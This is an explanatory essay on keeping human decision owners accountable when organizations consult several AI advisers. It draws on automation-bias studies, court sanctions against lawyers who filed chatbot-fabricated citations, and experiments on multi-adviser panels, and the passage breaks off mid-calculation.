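# Keeping people accountable when an organization consults several AI systems

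## What it means to consult several AI systems and stay accountable

Consulting several AI systems means putting a question to more than one of them, usually models from different companies, and comparing the answers before deciding. Firms and public agencies do this because one system's answer may reveal an error in another's, much as a second doctor may catch the first one's mistake. Each system acts as an AI adviser, meaning that a person considers its output but makes the decision. That person, the decision owner, is accountable for the decision, which here means being obliged to explain it to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

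Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in 2025 that he uses ChatGPT and the French service LeChat, "if for nothing else than for a second opinion" (Min, 2025, *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*). His remarks don't make clear whether he asks both the same question. His press secretary described the chatbots as a sounding board and said no security-sensitive information went into them. Critics objected that voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT.

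That is a complaint about accountability, and it seems overstated. Swedish voters and members of parliament can question Kristersson and remove him, even if he consults chatbots. Both had a chance to remove him in the autumn of 2026. His coalition lost its majority in September, but parliament confirmed him for a second term on 30 November, as Cole (2026) reported in *Sweden set for new right-wing government as left fumbles grip on power*. The complaint would be stronger if he could explain some decision only by citing a chatbot's answer.

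### Three ways to arrange the advisers

Suppose a city engineer has to decide whether to close a footbridge, and has an inspection report and three AI advisers to hand.

The engineer can run the advisers in parallel, giving each the same report and the same question without showing it the others' answers. Two recommend keeping the bridge open, and one recommends closing it because of corrosion on a bearing. The lone recommendation is a dissent, meaning a conclusion that differs from the majority of advisers or from the final decision. Running the advisers in parallel makes the dissent hard to miss, but it takes time, because somebody has to read three answers and then check the bearing in the inspection report, which is the primary evidence.

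Or one adviser can write a draft and another can check it. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used this arrangement for a large review of research. AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the numbers, and a second agent, built on a different model family, rechecked a random sample of papers at each stage. The two agreed closely. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage by hand, which they called a sanity check, and warned that models from different families may still make similar errors. This is called correlated error, and it makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers then signed off on the paper by declaring that they "take full responsibility" for it, formally adopting work done mostly by machines as their own. If the drafting model revises its text after the check and the engineer receives only the revision,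 the worry about the bearing may be missing.

The remaining option is a synthesizer, a model that reads all the answers and combines them into one report. Several companies sell tools that do this. A single report is the quickest to read, but it is also where a dissent is most easily lost, because "on balance, keep the bridge open" could fairly summarize either a two-to-one split or a unanimous view.

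Displaying the separate answers does not automatically fix this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that assessed both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments behind it. The researchers chose cases in which the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. People who saw agreement still followed the advice more, while people who saw disagreement behaved no differently from those who saw only the combined advice. This is evidence against assuming that people will make good use of disagreement once they can see it, though the result may not carry over to three separate advisers and a bridge, because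 both assessments came from one system and the stakes were low.

The role an organization gives a model can also affect decisions. Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions supported by language models and identified 17 recurring patterns in how people and models work together. They tried different patterns on clinical diagnostic cases and found that the choice of pattern could change the models' outputs and the resulting decisions. So whoever sets up the AI advisers may influence the decision before the engineer reads their advice.

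### Who answers, who caused it and who pays

The engineer keeps the bridge open. A week later a deck panel gives way and a cyclist breaks a wrist. A technician at the inspection firm had mistyped a load figure, and all three advisers had relied on it.

Causal responsibility, which concerns whose act or omission caused the harm, lies mainly with the technician. Accountability falls on the engineer, who signed the decision and must now explain it to a council committee that can issue a reprimand. Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, such as paying compensation. In many legal systems it would fall on the city, which owns the bridge and employs the engineer, though the city might then try to recover the money from the inspection firm. Being accountable doesn't necessarily mean being guilty, and the committee may well be satisfied if the engineer can show that they checked the report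 sensibly and had good reasons for the decision.

A person who consults an AI system may face liability whether they follow its recommendation or reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, while a doctor who rejects a correct one may be liable for disregarding available information. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, which reports that the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sokol advises doctors to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it, and to write that reason down, which is good advice outside medicine too.

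In the bridge case the committee can call an engineer to answer for the decision, but often there is no such person. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that nobody can say which of them is morally responsible, and each can truthfully point to the others. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing in the 1990s, with examples including the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, the manufacturer, and the hospitals and their staff all had some part in what happened. Each extra AI adviser adds contributors, including the company that trained it, the manager who bought it, and the colleague who wrote the standard prompt. If a synthesizer merges the answers, whoever configured it also contributes.

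Naming one person as accountable is the obvious remedy, but it can create what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases was the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors, and much of the later discussion focused on the pilots' errors.

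The British Post Office scandal was similar in some ways, although the software involved was an accounting system, not AI. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, for theft and false accounting based on shortfalls that its Horizon system had miscalculated. The subpostmasters had to answer for figures they could not break down. TechTarget's *What is automation bias* notes that Horizon, unlike the paper accounts before it, offered no way to explain a shortfall.

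Naming a decision owner addresses the problem of many hands, where responsibility is spread among so many people that no one can be held accountable. But it can also create a moral crumple zone, where the owner is blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The result depends on whether the owner had the time, evidence and authority to overrule the AI advisers. An engineer who has four minutes to review each bridge, and whose manager questions every closure, has too little time and authority to do so.

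### Automation bias

Time and authority are not enough if the owner simply goes along with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite contrary evidence. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on several years of experiments, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone fails to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

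Skitka's group counted how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. For six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed these bad instructions an average of 3.92 times out of six, even though they knew that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Yet over all 100 events, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. An aid can improve overall performance while introducing a new kind of error, which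 is a large part of why automation bias is hard to spot from inside an organization.

In the best-known medical demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, which built up trust, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

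| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers compare images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, so they don't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have unaided. The researchers made up the suggestions without using an AI system. As Sánchez notes, 12 errors in 40 is also far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The experiment predates 2025, and radiologists who now work with AI every day may treat its suggestions differently. The experiment is good evidence that experienced professionals are susceptible to bad advice, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often such advice misleads them at work.

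In a newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI product with ten readers from the English breast-screening service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with AI support. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with the AI. These are omission errors, and this time there is an unaided baseline to compare them with. Commission errors did not increase in the same way. Of the cases that the AI wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent with the AI and only 21 per cent without it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes in the test set, and Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports as further limits that the study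 covered one vendor's software and that the readers had little practice with AI.

Experience may help more against false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63 per cent to 23 per cent. The share did not change for very experienced readers. The groups were very small, with 30 ratings each.

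None of this is unique to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and did about equally badly in both cases. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms of the bias, which differ morally. In the weak form, people follow a system without consulting contrary evidence that was readily at hand. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. The article links the weak form to negligence. An engineer who never opened the inspection report would struggle to defend the decision to the committee, even if all three advisers had agreed.

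### How researchers measure reliance

Most of this research borrows a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A person (the judge) gives an answer alone, then sees advice, then gives a final answer. With numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the engineer first puts the bridge's safe load at 4 tonnes, an adviser puts it at 6, and the engineer settles on 5, the weight is (5 − 4) ÷ (6 − 4) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the engineer ignored the advice, and 1 means the engineer adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the divisor is zero. More seriously, it doesn't show whether the final answer is accurate. The weight here is 0.5 whether the safe load is 5.5 tonnes, which makes moving to 5 wise, or 3 tonnes, which makes it dangerous.

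Researchers therefore also ask whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Mishra and colleagues describe one way to score it, using two separate rates: how often people who started out wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people who started out right keep their answer when given incorrect advice.

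An invented example shows why both are needed. Suppose an official has 100 yes-or-no decisions to make and would get 70 right alone, while the adviser would get 80 right.

- On 60 cases both are right, and on 10 both are wrong. The advice changes nothing.
- On 20 cases the official starts out wrong and the adviser is right. The official switches on 15 of them, a rate of 75 per cent.
- On 10 cases the official starts out right and the adviser is wrong. The official holds firm on 4, a rate of 40 per cent.

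The final score is 60 + 15 + 4 = 79, which is nine points above the official's score without advice and one point below the adviser's score alone. Accepting all the correct advice and rejecting all the wrong advice would have given 90. A manager who looked only at the improvement from 70 to 79 would call the tool a success and miss that the official gave up six of ten correct answers because of wrong advice.

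Most of the people in these experiments are not professionals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

### Whether the person improves the result

On average, experiments find the same pattern as in that example, with the combination doing better than the person and worse than the machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better, the human alone or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

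The average hides an important difference. When the human alone was better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the pool kept the interface and the AI's accuracy of 73 per cent the same across different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so the AI would have done better without them. People identifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, which is plausible but remains a hypothesis. Combining humans and AI led to losses overall on tasks that involved choosing among set options (g = −0.27), as most official decisions do.

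Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published the automated review described earlier, which covers 420 papers on generative systems only. Humans working with AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison. The 2024 analysis had found no significant benefit from having the AI explain itself, but in the newer one people gained more over working alone when it did. Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, is more doubtful about explanations and more hopeful about getting people to verify the advice themselves. The automated review also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but it cannot show that the division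 of labour was the cause.

Results of individual studies vary widely around these averages. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians scored a median of 76 per cent on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. By contrast, medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* diagnosed more accurately with a language model than either they or the model did alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that even a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, raised people's scores by 16 percentage points, compared with 24 for the much stronger GPT-4o, and that the people who gained most drew information out of the model and checked it for errors. All of these models are now well behind the best. As AI systems outperform people at more kinds of decisions, more organizations will be in the situation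 where the 2024 analysis found losses.

These results don't justify removing the person, because the experiments measured things like accuracy and speed, not whether anyone could explain the decision to the people it affected. Vaccaro and colleagues say that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, it is reasonable to compare the combination with the unaided human, and the combination does better in that comparison. But an organization that keeps a decision owner for accountability should not assume, without measuring, that it also gets better decisions than its best adviser would make alone.

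## A lawyer who checked one chatbot with three others

A lawyer who signs a court paper vouches for it, and a judge who finds something wrong can demand an explanation and impose a penalty. That makes the lawyer a decision owner in a strict sense. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal applied this duty to vouch to a lawyer who had used one chatbot to rewrite his briefs and others to check them.

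Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued Land of the Free, L.P. and its co-defendant over unpaid wages and commissions, and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed. He wrote the first drafts of the briefs and "enhanced" them with ChatGPT. He then ran the enhanced versions through other AI platforms to check for errors and filed them without reading them.

Mostafavi told the Daily Journal that he had asked ChatGPT to make the writing look more professional and then "looked at the format, not the content" (*State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI 'hallucinations'*, 2025). In LAist's *LA attorney issued historic fine over ChatGPT fabrications*, he also said he hadn't known ChatGPT would add case citations. If so, the fabrications entered at a step he thought would only polish the writing.

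The opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases existed, but the quoted words did not appear in them. One quotation, supposedly from *Schimmel v. Levin*, was about repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), a subject that does not come up in the real decision. At least one case seems not to exist. The reply brief had many more fabricated quotations.

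The opposing lawyer, Michael Yadegari, noticed none of this, but the judges did, and they ordered Mostafavi to explain why they should not sanction him. He replied that he had not known AI systems could invent sources, that most of his citations were accurate, and that he should be allowed to correct the briefs instead of paying a penalty.

The judges refused and fined him $10,000, payable to the court. They also told him to give his client a copy of the opinion and had the clerk send one to the State Bar, which disciplines California lawyers. They called the fine conservative, because he had expressed remorse and said the errors were unintentional. A referral of this kind can matter more than the fine. The California Courts Newsroom's *Two Attorneys Face Disciplinary Charges, Third Agrees to License Suspension* (2026) reports that the State Bar has since pursued several other lawyers over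 AI-generated filings. Nothing suggested that Noland knew about the fabrications, so the judges considered her arguments anyway. She lost the appeal because they rejected those arguments.

The California Court of Appeal based the penalty on a duty much older than chatbots, which is that lawyers must read the cases they cite to make sure they support the argument. The judges wrote that no court paper should contain any citation, from AI or any other source, that the lawyer responsible for submitting it has not "personally read and verified". They compared AI output with a draft by a law clerk or intern, which a competent lawyer would also check before filing. They saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI, but they did not accept ignorance as an excuse, because courts and newspapers had discussed invented citations for years and the State Bar had told lawyers in November 2023 to review and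 correct what these tools produce.

The judges also declined to make Mostafavi pay the other side's legal fees, because Yadegari had neither alerted them to the fabrications nor submitted a declaration of what the fees were. He had apparently learned of the fabrications only from the court's order. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does Fee Denial Signal New Expectations for Detecting Opposing Counsel’s AI Hallucinations?* (2025) suggests that professional competence may now include vigilance about an opponent's citations, and the title of Bloomberg Law's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* (2025) goes further. The decision gives lawyers a financial reason to check their opponents' citations, but it seems weak support for a duty to do so, since the refusal had two grounds and the judges still awarded the defendants their ordinary appeal costs.

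### Two failures, not one

Nobody compared the quotations with the cases, which were the primary evidence, and the person who signed the briefs did not read them. These were separate failures, and fixing one would not have fixed the other.

If Mostafavi had read the enhanced briefs closely without looking up the cases, he might have noticed quotations he had not put there, since he wrote the first drafts. But invented citations look like real ones, with a plausible case name, court and year, so he could easily have missed them.

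Suppose a paralegal had checked every quotation against its source and removed the false ones, but Mostafavi had still filed the briefs unread. The citations would have been accurate and the briefs better. But he would not have known what arguments he was making to the court, and he could hardly have explained them if a judge had asked, so the client would still have had no decision owner.

### Why the other chatbots didn't prevent it

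The judges named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as tools that Mostafavi had relied on. Nobody outside the case knows which of them did the checking, what he asked them to look for, or what the results were, because the judges did not record these details.

The checking tools may have missed the fabrications because they had no access to the cases and could assess only whether a citation looked right. Mostafavi may have asked them about grammar and not about sources. Or one of the tools may have flagged the fabrications in a reply that he never read. Some of the fabrications may also have come from the checkers themselves. The judges attributed the false material to his reliance on AI tools generally and did not trace each quotation to a particular tool.

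James Mixon, the managing attorney of the same court, gives a more definite account in a personal capacity. He writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (Mixon, 2025) that the platforms "amplified each other's fabrications" and had no mechanism for detecting them. This is possible, and models from different companies do share errors, but the judges made no such finding, and Mixon cites no record of what the tools were given or what they returned. The case is also a poor guide to how often AI checking works, because judges have no reason to write about it when a lawyer's chatbots catch every invented case before filing.

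What the case does show is that three more chatbots are no protection if nobody opens the sources or reads the result.

### Five signatures in Kansas

Mostafavi was the only lawyer the California judges held responsible. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to divide responsibility among five lawyers who had signed the same two briefs, though only one had used AI.

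Lexos Media IP had accused Overstock of infringing patents on changing the appearance of a website's cursor. Overstock asked the court to exclude Lexos's technical expert, who had used an incomplete definition of "cursor image". Sandeep Seth, an outside lawyer with more than 30 years' experience, drafted Lexos's response to that request. He reproduced his ChatGPT prompts in a sworn declaration attached to Lexos's *Response to Show Cause Order* (2026). In the first prompt, he asked for an argument against exclusion, based on case law. In the second, he told ChatGPT to take the role of a judge and write an order denying Overstock's request. He thought the role would help it find the best cases.

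The resulting brief contained eleven misstatements of legal authority, and Seth repeated some of them in the other brief. One of the cases, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, does not exist. Its case number belonged to a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled.

Seth said he had meant to check the citations but failed to while his mother and aunt were dying in hospital. Robinson was sympathetic, but pointed out that he could have asked a colleague for help or the court for more time. Overstock's lawyers, unlike Yadegari, did check the citations, and attached a table of the bad ones to their reply. When Lexos's lawyers asked to file a corrected brief with new authority, Robinson allowed only a version with the false material removed.

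All five lawyers received a public admonishment. The other penalties varied.

| Lawyer | Part in the two briefs | Further penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Seth, co-counsel | Researched with ChatGPT and drafted; did not check the results | $5,000; loss of permission to appear in this court; must report himself to disciplinary authorities and file new checking procedures |
| Christopher Joe, lead attorney | Signed without reading | $3,000; must file new checking procedures for his firm |
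| Kenneth Kula, senior counsel | Signed without reading | $3,000 |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read both in full; did not check citations | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, associate | Drafted other parts of one brief; made minor edits to Seth's work | None |

Robinson found that all five had broken Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. A signer can't delegate that inquiry, so it was no defence that the other four knew nothing about ChatGPT. She set each penalty according to relative fault, and noted that Joe and Kula could have avoided the risk simply by not signing.

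Doell was the most junior lawyer on the case, and nobody expected him to second-guess Seth's legal research. Robinson wrote that his superiors had put him in "an untenable position", which comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Robinson still found that Doell had broken the rule, but she put the cost on the people who had the authority to organize the work properly.

Cooper's part best shows the difference between reading and checking. He read both briefs in full on the day they were due and noticed nothing wrong. He had read an earlier filing carefully enough to spot and fix an incomplete citation, but reading alone could not reveal a false citation that was complete.

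Robinson also gave weight to Cooper's remorse, his acceptance that he had a duty to check, and the changes at his firm, whereas Joe and Kula accepted no responsibility. The $2,000 gap between his fine and theirs therefore shouldn't be treated only as credit for reading. Other federal courts might not have fined anyone. The federal appeals court covering New York requires a finding of bad faith before a judge imposes Rule 11 sanctions unprompted, at least where the lawyers have had no chance to withdraw the document, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas acknowledged.

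### Splitting drafting, checking and signing

Neither ruling stops a firm from having one person draft, another check and a third sign. But both courts treated the signature as a statement that the checking had happened, and the signer has to be able to show that it did.

How far a signer may rely on a colleague's check is less clear. The California judges wanted the responsible lawyer to check personally. Robinson condemned "blind reliance" on another lawyer, which may still allow a signer to rely on a colleague after seeing good evidence of a careful check. She didn't have to decide that question because nobody had checked carefully.

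California has since put a version of the duty into statute. SB 574, which became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026), requires lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to verify material produced with AI (California Courts Newsroom, *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI*, 2026). An earlier draft prohibited citations that "the attorney" responsible for submitting a document had not personally read and verified, but the amended text refers to "an attorney" responsible (law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *SB 574 Advances*). The change seems to let one of several responsible lawyers do the reading for the others, though a court could interpret it more strictly.

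A firm can't protect its signers by keeping them ignorant of how colleagues produced a draft. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports a $7,500 penalty in another California appeal, where the judges held the signer responsible for the brief's inaccuracies whether or not AI had caused them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, took the same position in a June disciplinary order, *LNU v. Blanche* (2026). The judges warned lawyers to read everything cited in a filing, however it was drafted.

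The safest arrangement is therefore for one lawyer to open every cited case and sign the brief. This would take perhaps a day for a brief with 23 quotations. Colleagues who have not opened the cases should not sign.

If the firm assigns the checking to someone else, that person needs to know it is their job. They also need enough time to do it and enough standing to tell a senior colleague that a citation is wrong. Doell was not assigned to check. The checker should also list the sources they opened so that the signer can inspect the list. Whoever drafts should mark any passage that came from an AI system. Seth told none of his colleagues that he had used AI, and Cooper changed how he worked once he found out.

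Software can do some of the checking, but someone still has to read the results. Cooper now checks each citation himself, runs the document through a Westlaw tool that compares quotations and citations with the source material, or does both. Unlike asking another chatbot whether a brief looks right, this comparison brings in the primary evidence.

Banning AI is not an adequate substitute. Joe's firm already had a ban, and its lawyers argued that this should spare them. Robinson disagreed, because the firm had not shown that it backed the ban with training, enforcement or verification, and because the ban didn't bind outside lawyers such as Seth. Seth's promise never to use AI to find cases again didn't satisfy her either, since it wouldn't ensure that anyone checked the citations in his next brief.

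## Experiments in which people decide with a panel of AI advisers

Experiments can show, within limits, how people behave when they read advice from several AI systems. Mostafavi's case can't show this because he filed his briefs without reading them. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from panels of one, three or five AI advisers and measured how often the advice moved them towards right and wrong answers.

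### One adviser, three or five

The participants came from a Japanese crowdsourcing platform, where people do small online jobs for pay. Each made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three topics. Some read profiles based on US census data from around 1994 and predicted whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. The researchers knew the correct answer in every case.

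The experiment used the judge-advisor design and presented the advisers one after another. After each adviser, participants had to identify the features it had highlighted, which made the explanations hard to skip.

Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that makes a prediction by following a series of questions about the profile. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on 500 cases and, for each task, kept 30 to 36 that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases (70 per cent) right. GPT-4o then wrote a short explanation of each prediction based on the three features that mattered most to it. The trees were equally accurate but made some of their mistakes on different cases, so any benefit from a larger panel had to come from combining their advice.

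Before seeing advice, participants were right 64 per cent of the time on average. On the income task, their final accuracy averaged 70.6 per cent with one adviser and 73.7 per cent with three. On the dating task, the median rose from 64 to 68 per cent. On the recidivism task, panel size made no significant difference. Accuracy with five advisers was not significantly higher than with one on any task, although the difference was close to significant on dating. Each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the larger panel.

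The gain on income amounts to about one and a half extra correct predictions in 50. It raised participants' accuracy further above the 70 per cent that any adviser would have scored alone. But they may not have beaten a simple majority vote. Tsuchiya and Baba note that in earlier research, voting or averaging usually did better than people who weighed the advice themselves.

### What unanimity does

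When three advisers answer a yes-or-no question, either all three agree or two outvote one. Tsuchiya and Baba compared how people treated the majority's answer in each situation when their own first answer differed from it.

In the income task, people who started out wrong switched to a correct panel's answer 90 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46 per cent when it was split. People who started out right kept their answer against a wrong panel 21 per cent of the time when it was unanimous and 60 per cent when it was split. The same pattern was weaker in the other tasks.

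| Task | Switched to a correct majority: unanimous / split | Kept a correct answer against a wrong majority: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 21% / 60% |
| Recidivism | 54% / 31% | 42% / 75% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 32% / 65% |

Whether it pays to defer to a unanimous panel depends on how often the panel is right when it contradicts you. Call that share p. Using the income rates:

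accuracy when deferring as people did to a unanimous panel = 0.90p + 0.21(1 − p)

accuracy when deferring as people did to a split panel = 0.46p + 0.60(1 − p)

The two behaviours are equally accurate when p is about 0.47, meaning the panel is right in about 47 per cent of these contested cases. If the panel is right in 70 per cent of them, the more deferential behaviour gives 69 per cent accuracy and the more cautious behaviour gives 50 per cent. If the panel is right in only 30 per cent, the deferential behaviour gives 42 per cent and the cautious behaviour gives 56 per cent.

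In the experiment, participants got 57 per cent of contested income cases right when the panel was unanimous and 51 per cent when it was split. Unanimous panels were highly accurate overall, but many of the unanimous income cases were easy ones that participants had already got right. Participants' accuracy on such cases did not significantly improve after advice, but it did improve on the split cases.

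Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimity as over-reliance and attribute it partly to conformity, the tendency to align one's judgment with a group's. People may conform because they think the group is likely to be right, or because disagreeing with it is uncomfortable. Participants' comments included both reasons. One wrote that after repeated contrary advice "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", while another found the repetition "pressuring". Others said they had just counted votes.

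The researchers argue that vote counting can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy would then have kept rising with panel size. But accuracy might have stopped rising even if vote counting were the whole explanation, since trees trained on the same 500 cases probably share many mistakes, and extra votes from them may add little.

Agreement among the advisers also changed how confident people felt. On the income task, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 6 rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice from three advisers, and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice.

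### One dissenter and close splits

Participants' accuracy improved on all three tasks after advice from a panel of five that split four to one, but did not significantly improve on any of them when the panel split three to two.

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissent relieves the pressure to conform, but the evidence for this is mixed. People followed a four-to-one majority significantly less than a unanimous one on recidivism and dating, but not on income. Following the majority less also isn't always an improvement. On recidivism, the dissent seems mainly to have put people off good advice. People who started out wrong switched to a correct majority 68 per cent of the time when all five advisers agreed and 35 per cent when one dissented. People who started out right were no better at keeping their answers against a wrong majority when one adviser dissented (50 per cent) than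 when all five agreed (58 per cent), and the difference was not significant.

The researchers attribute the three-to-two result to confusion and the effort of sorting through five conflicting explanations. Alternatively, a close vote may contain too little information to help anyone. A rough calculation favours the researchers' account. If equally accurate advisers made independent errors, opposing votes would cancel out, and a three-to-two majority would be exactly as informative as a two-to-one majority. But people improved after two-to-one advice and not after three-to-two advice. The calculation is rough because the trees' errors were not independent and the closest votes may have fallen on the hardest cases.

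### Whether people felt the decision was theirs

After the predictions, Tsuchiya and Baba asked participants to rate, again from 0 to 6, whether they had decided on their own initiative. In the income task, the average rating was 3.87 with one adviser, 3.14 with three and 4.21 with five. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people move from autonomy to reliance and back to autonomy as the panel grows.

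This single result is weak support for that conclusion. The questionnaire had ten questions, asked in each of three tasks, and this was the only significant difference between panel sizes. Thirty comparisons would produce one or two such differences by chance.

A second study gave the advisers faces, names and a conversational style. This did not change accuracy or reliance on average, although one participant complained that "the third agent, William, felt a bit pushy". People in the income task reported more autonomy with these advisers than with the plain ones. But the researchers reused the first study's three-adviser group for this comparison. If that group's autonomy score was low by chance, the same chance result explains the autonomy findings in both studies.

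The answers about responsibility are more useful for organizations because, together with participants' behavior, they show that a decision owner can sincerely accept responsibility and still be easily led. Participants mostly rejected the idea that the AI was responsible for the outcome, with average ratings below 2 out of 6 for every task and panel size. One person predicting recidivism wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility." Yet participants in that same task gave up more than half of their correct answers when three advisers unanimously contradicted them.

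The exact percentages probably won't carry over to an office. A decision tree uses only the seven to eleven facts in a profile, and nobody can question it or ask it to look at something again. The language model wrote reasons for predictions it had not made. The participants were online workers making quick judgments about strangers, and none had to defend a decision to anyone. Unlike these participants, a knowledgeable person consulting a real panel also has a reason to side with the minority, because the panel's advisers differ in quality.

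### Always showing a second opinion

Tsuchiya and Baba showed every participant their whole panel's advice every time. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had earlier tested whether people do better when an AI recommendation always comes with a second opinion, and whether letting them choose when to see one helps.

Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model recommended an answer for each review and was right about 15 of them. Participants saw each recommendation immediately, without first answering on their own.

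In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinions came from crowd workers who had judged the same reviews earlier. The researchers picked workers who agreed with the model on about 77, 51 or 30 per cent of the reviews. Opinions from all three groups reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. With opinions from the workers who agreed most with the model, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, and people generally took longer to decide.

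Losing 6 points to gain 12 sounds like a good trade. But the gain applied only to the five reviews that the model got wrong, and the loss applied to the other 15:

0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 percentage points

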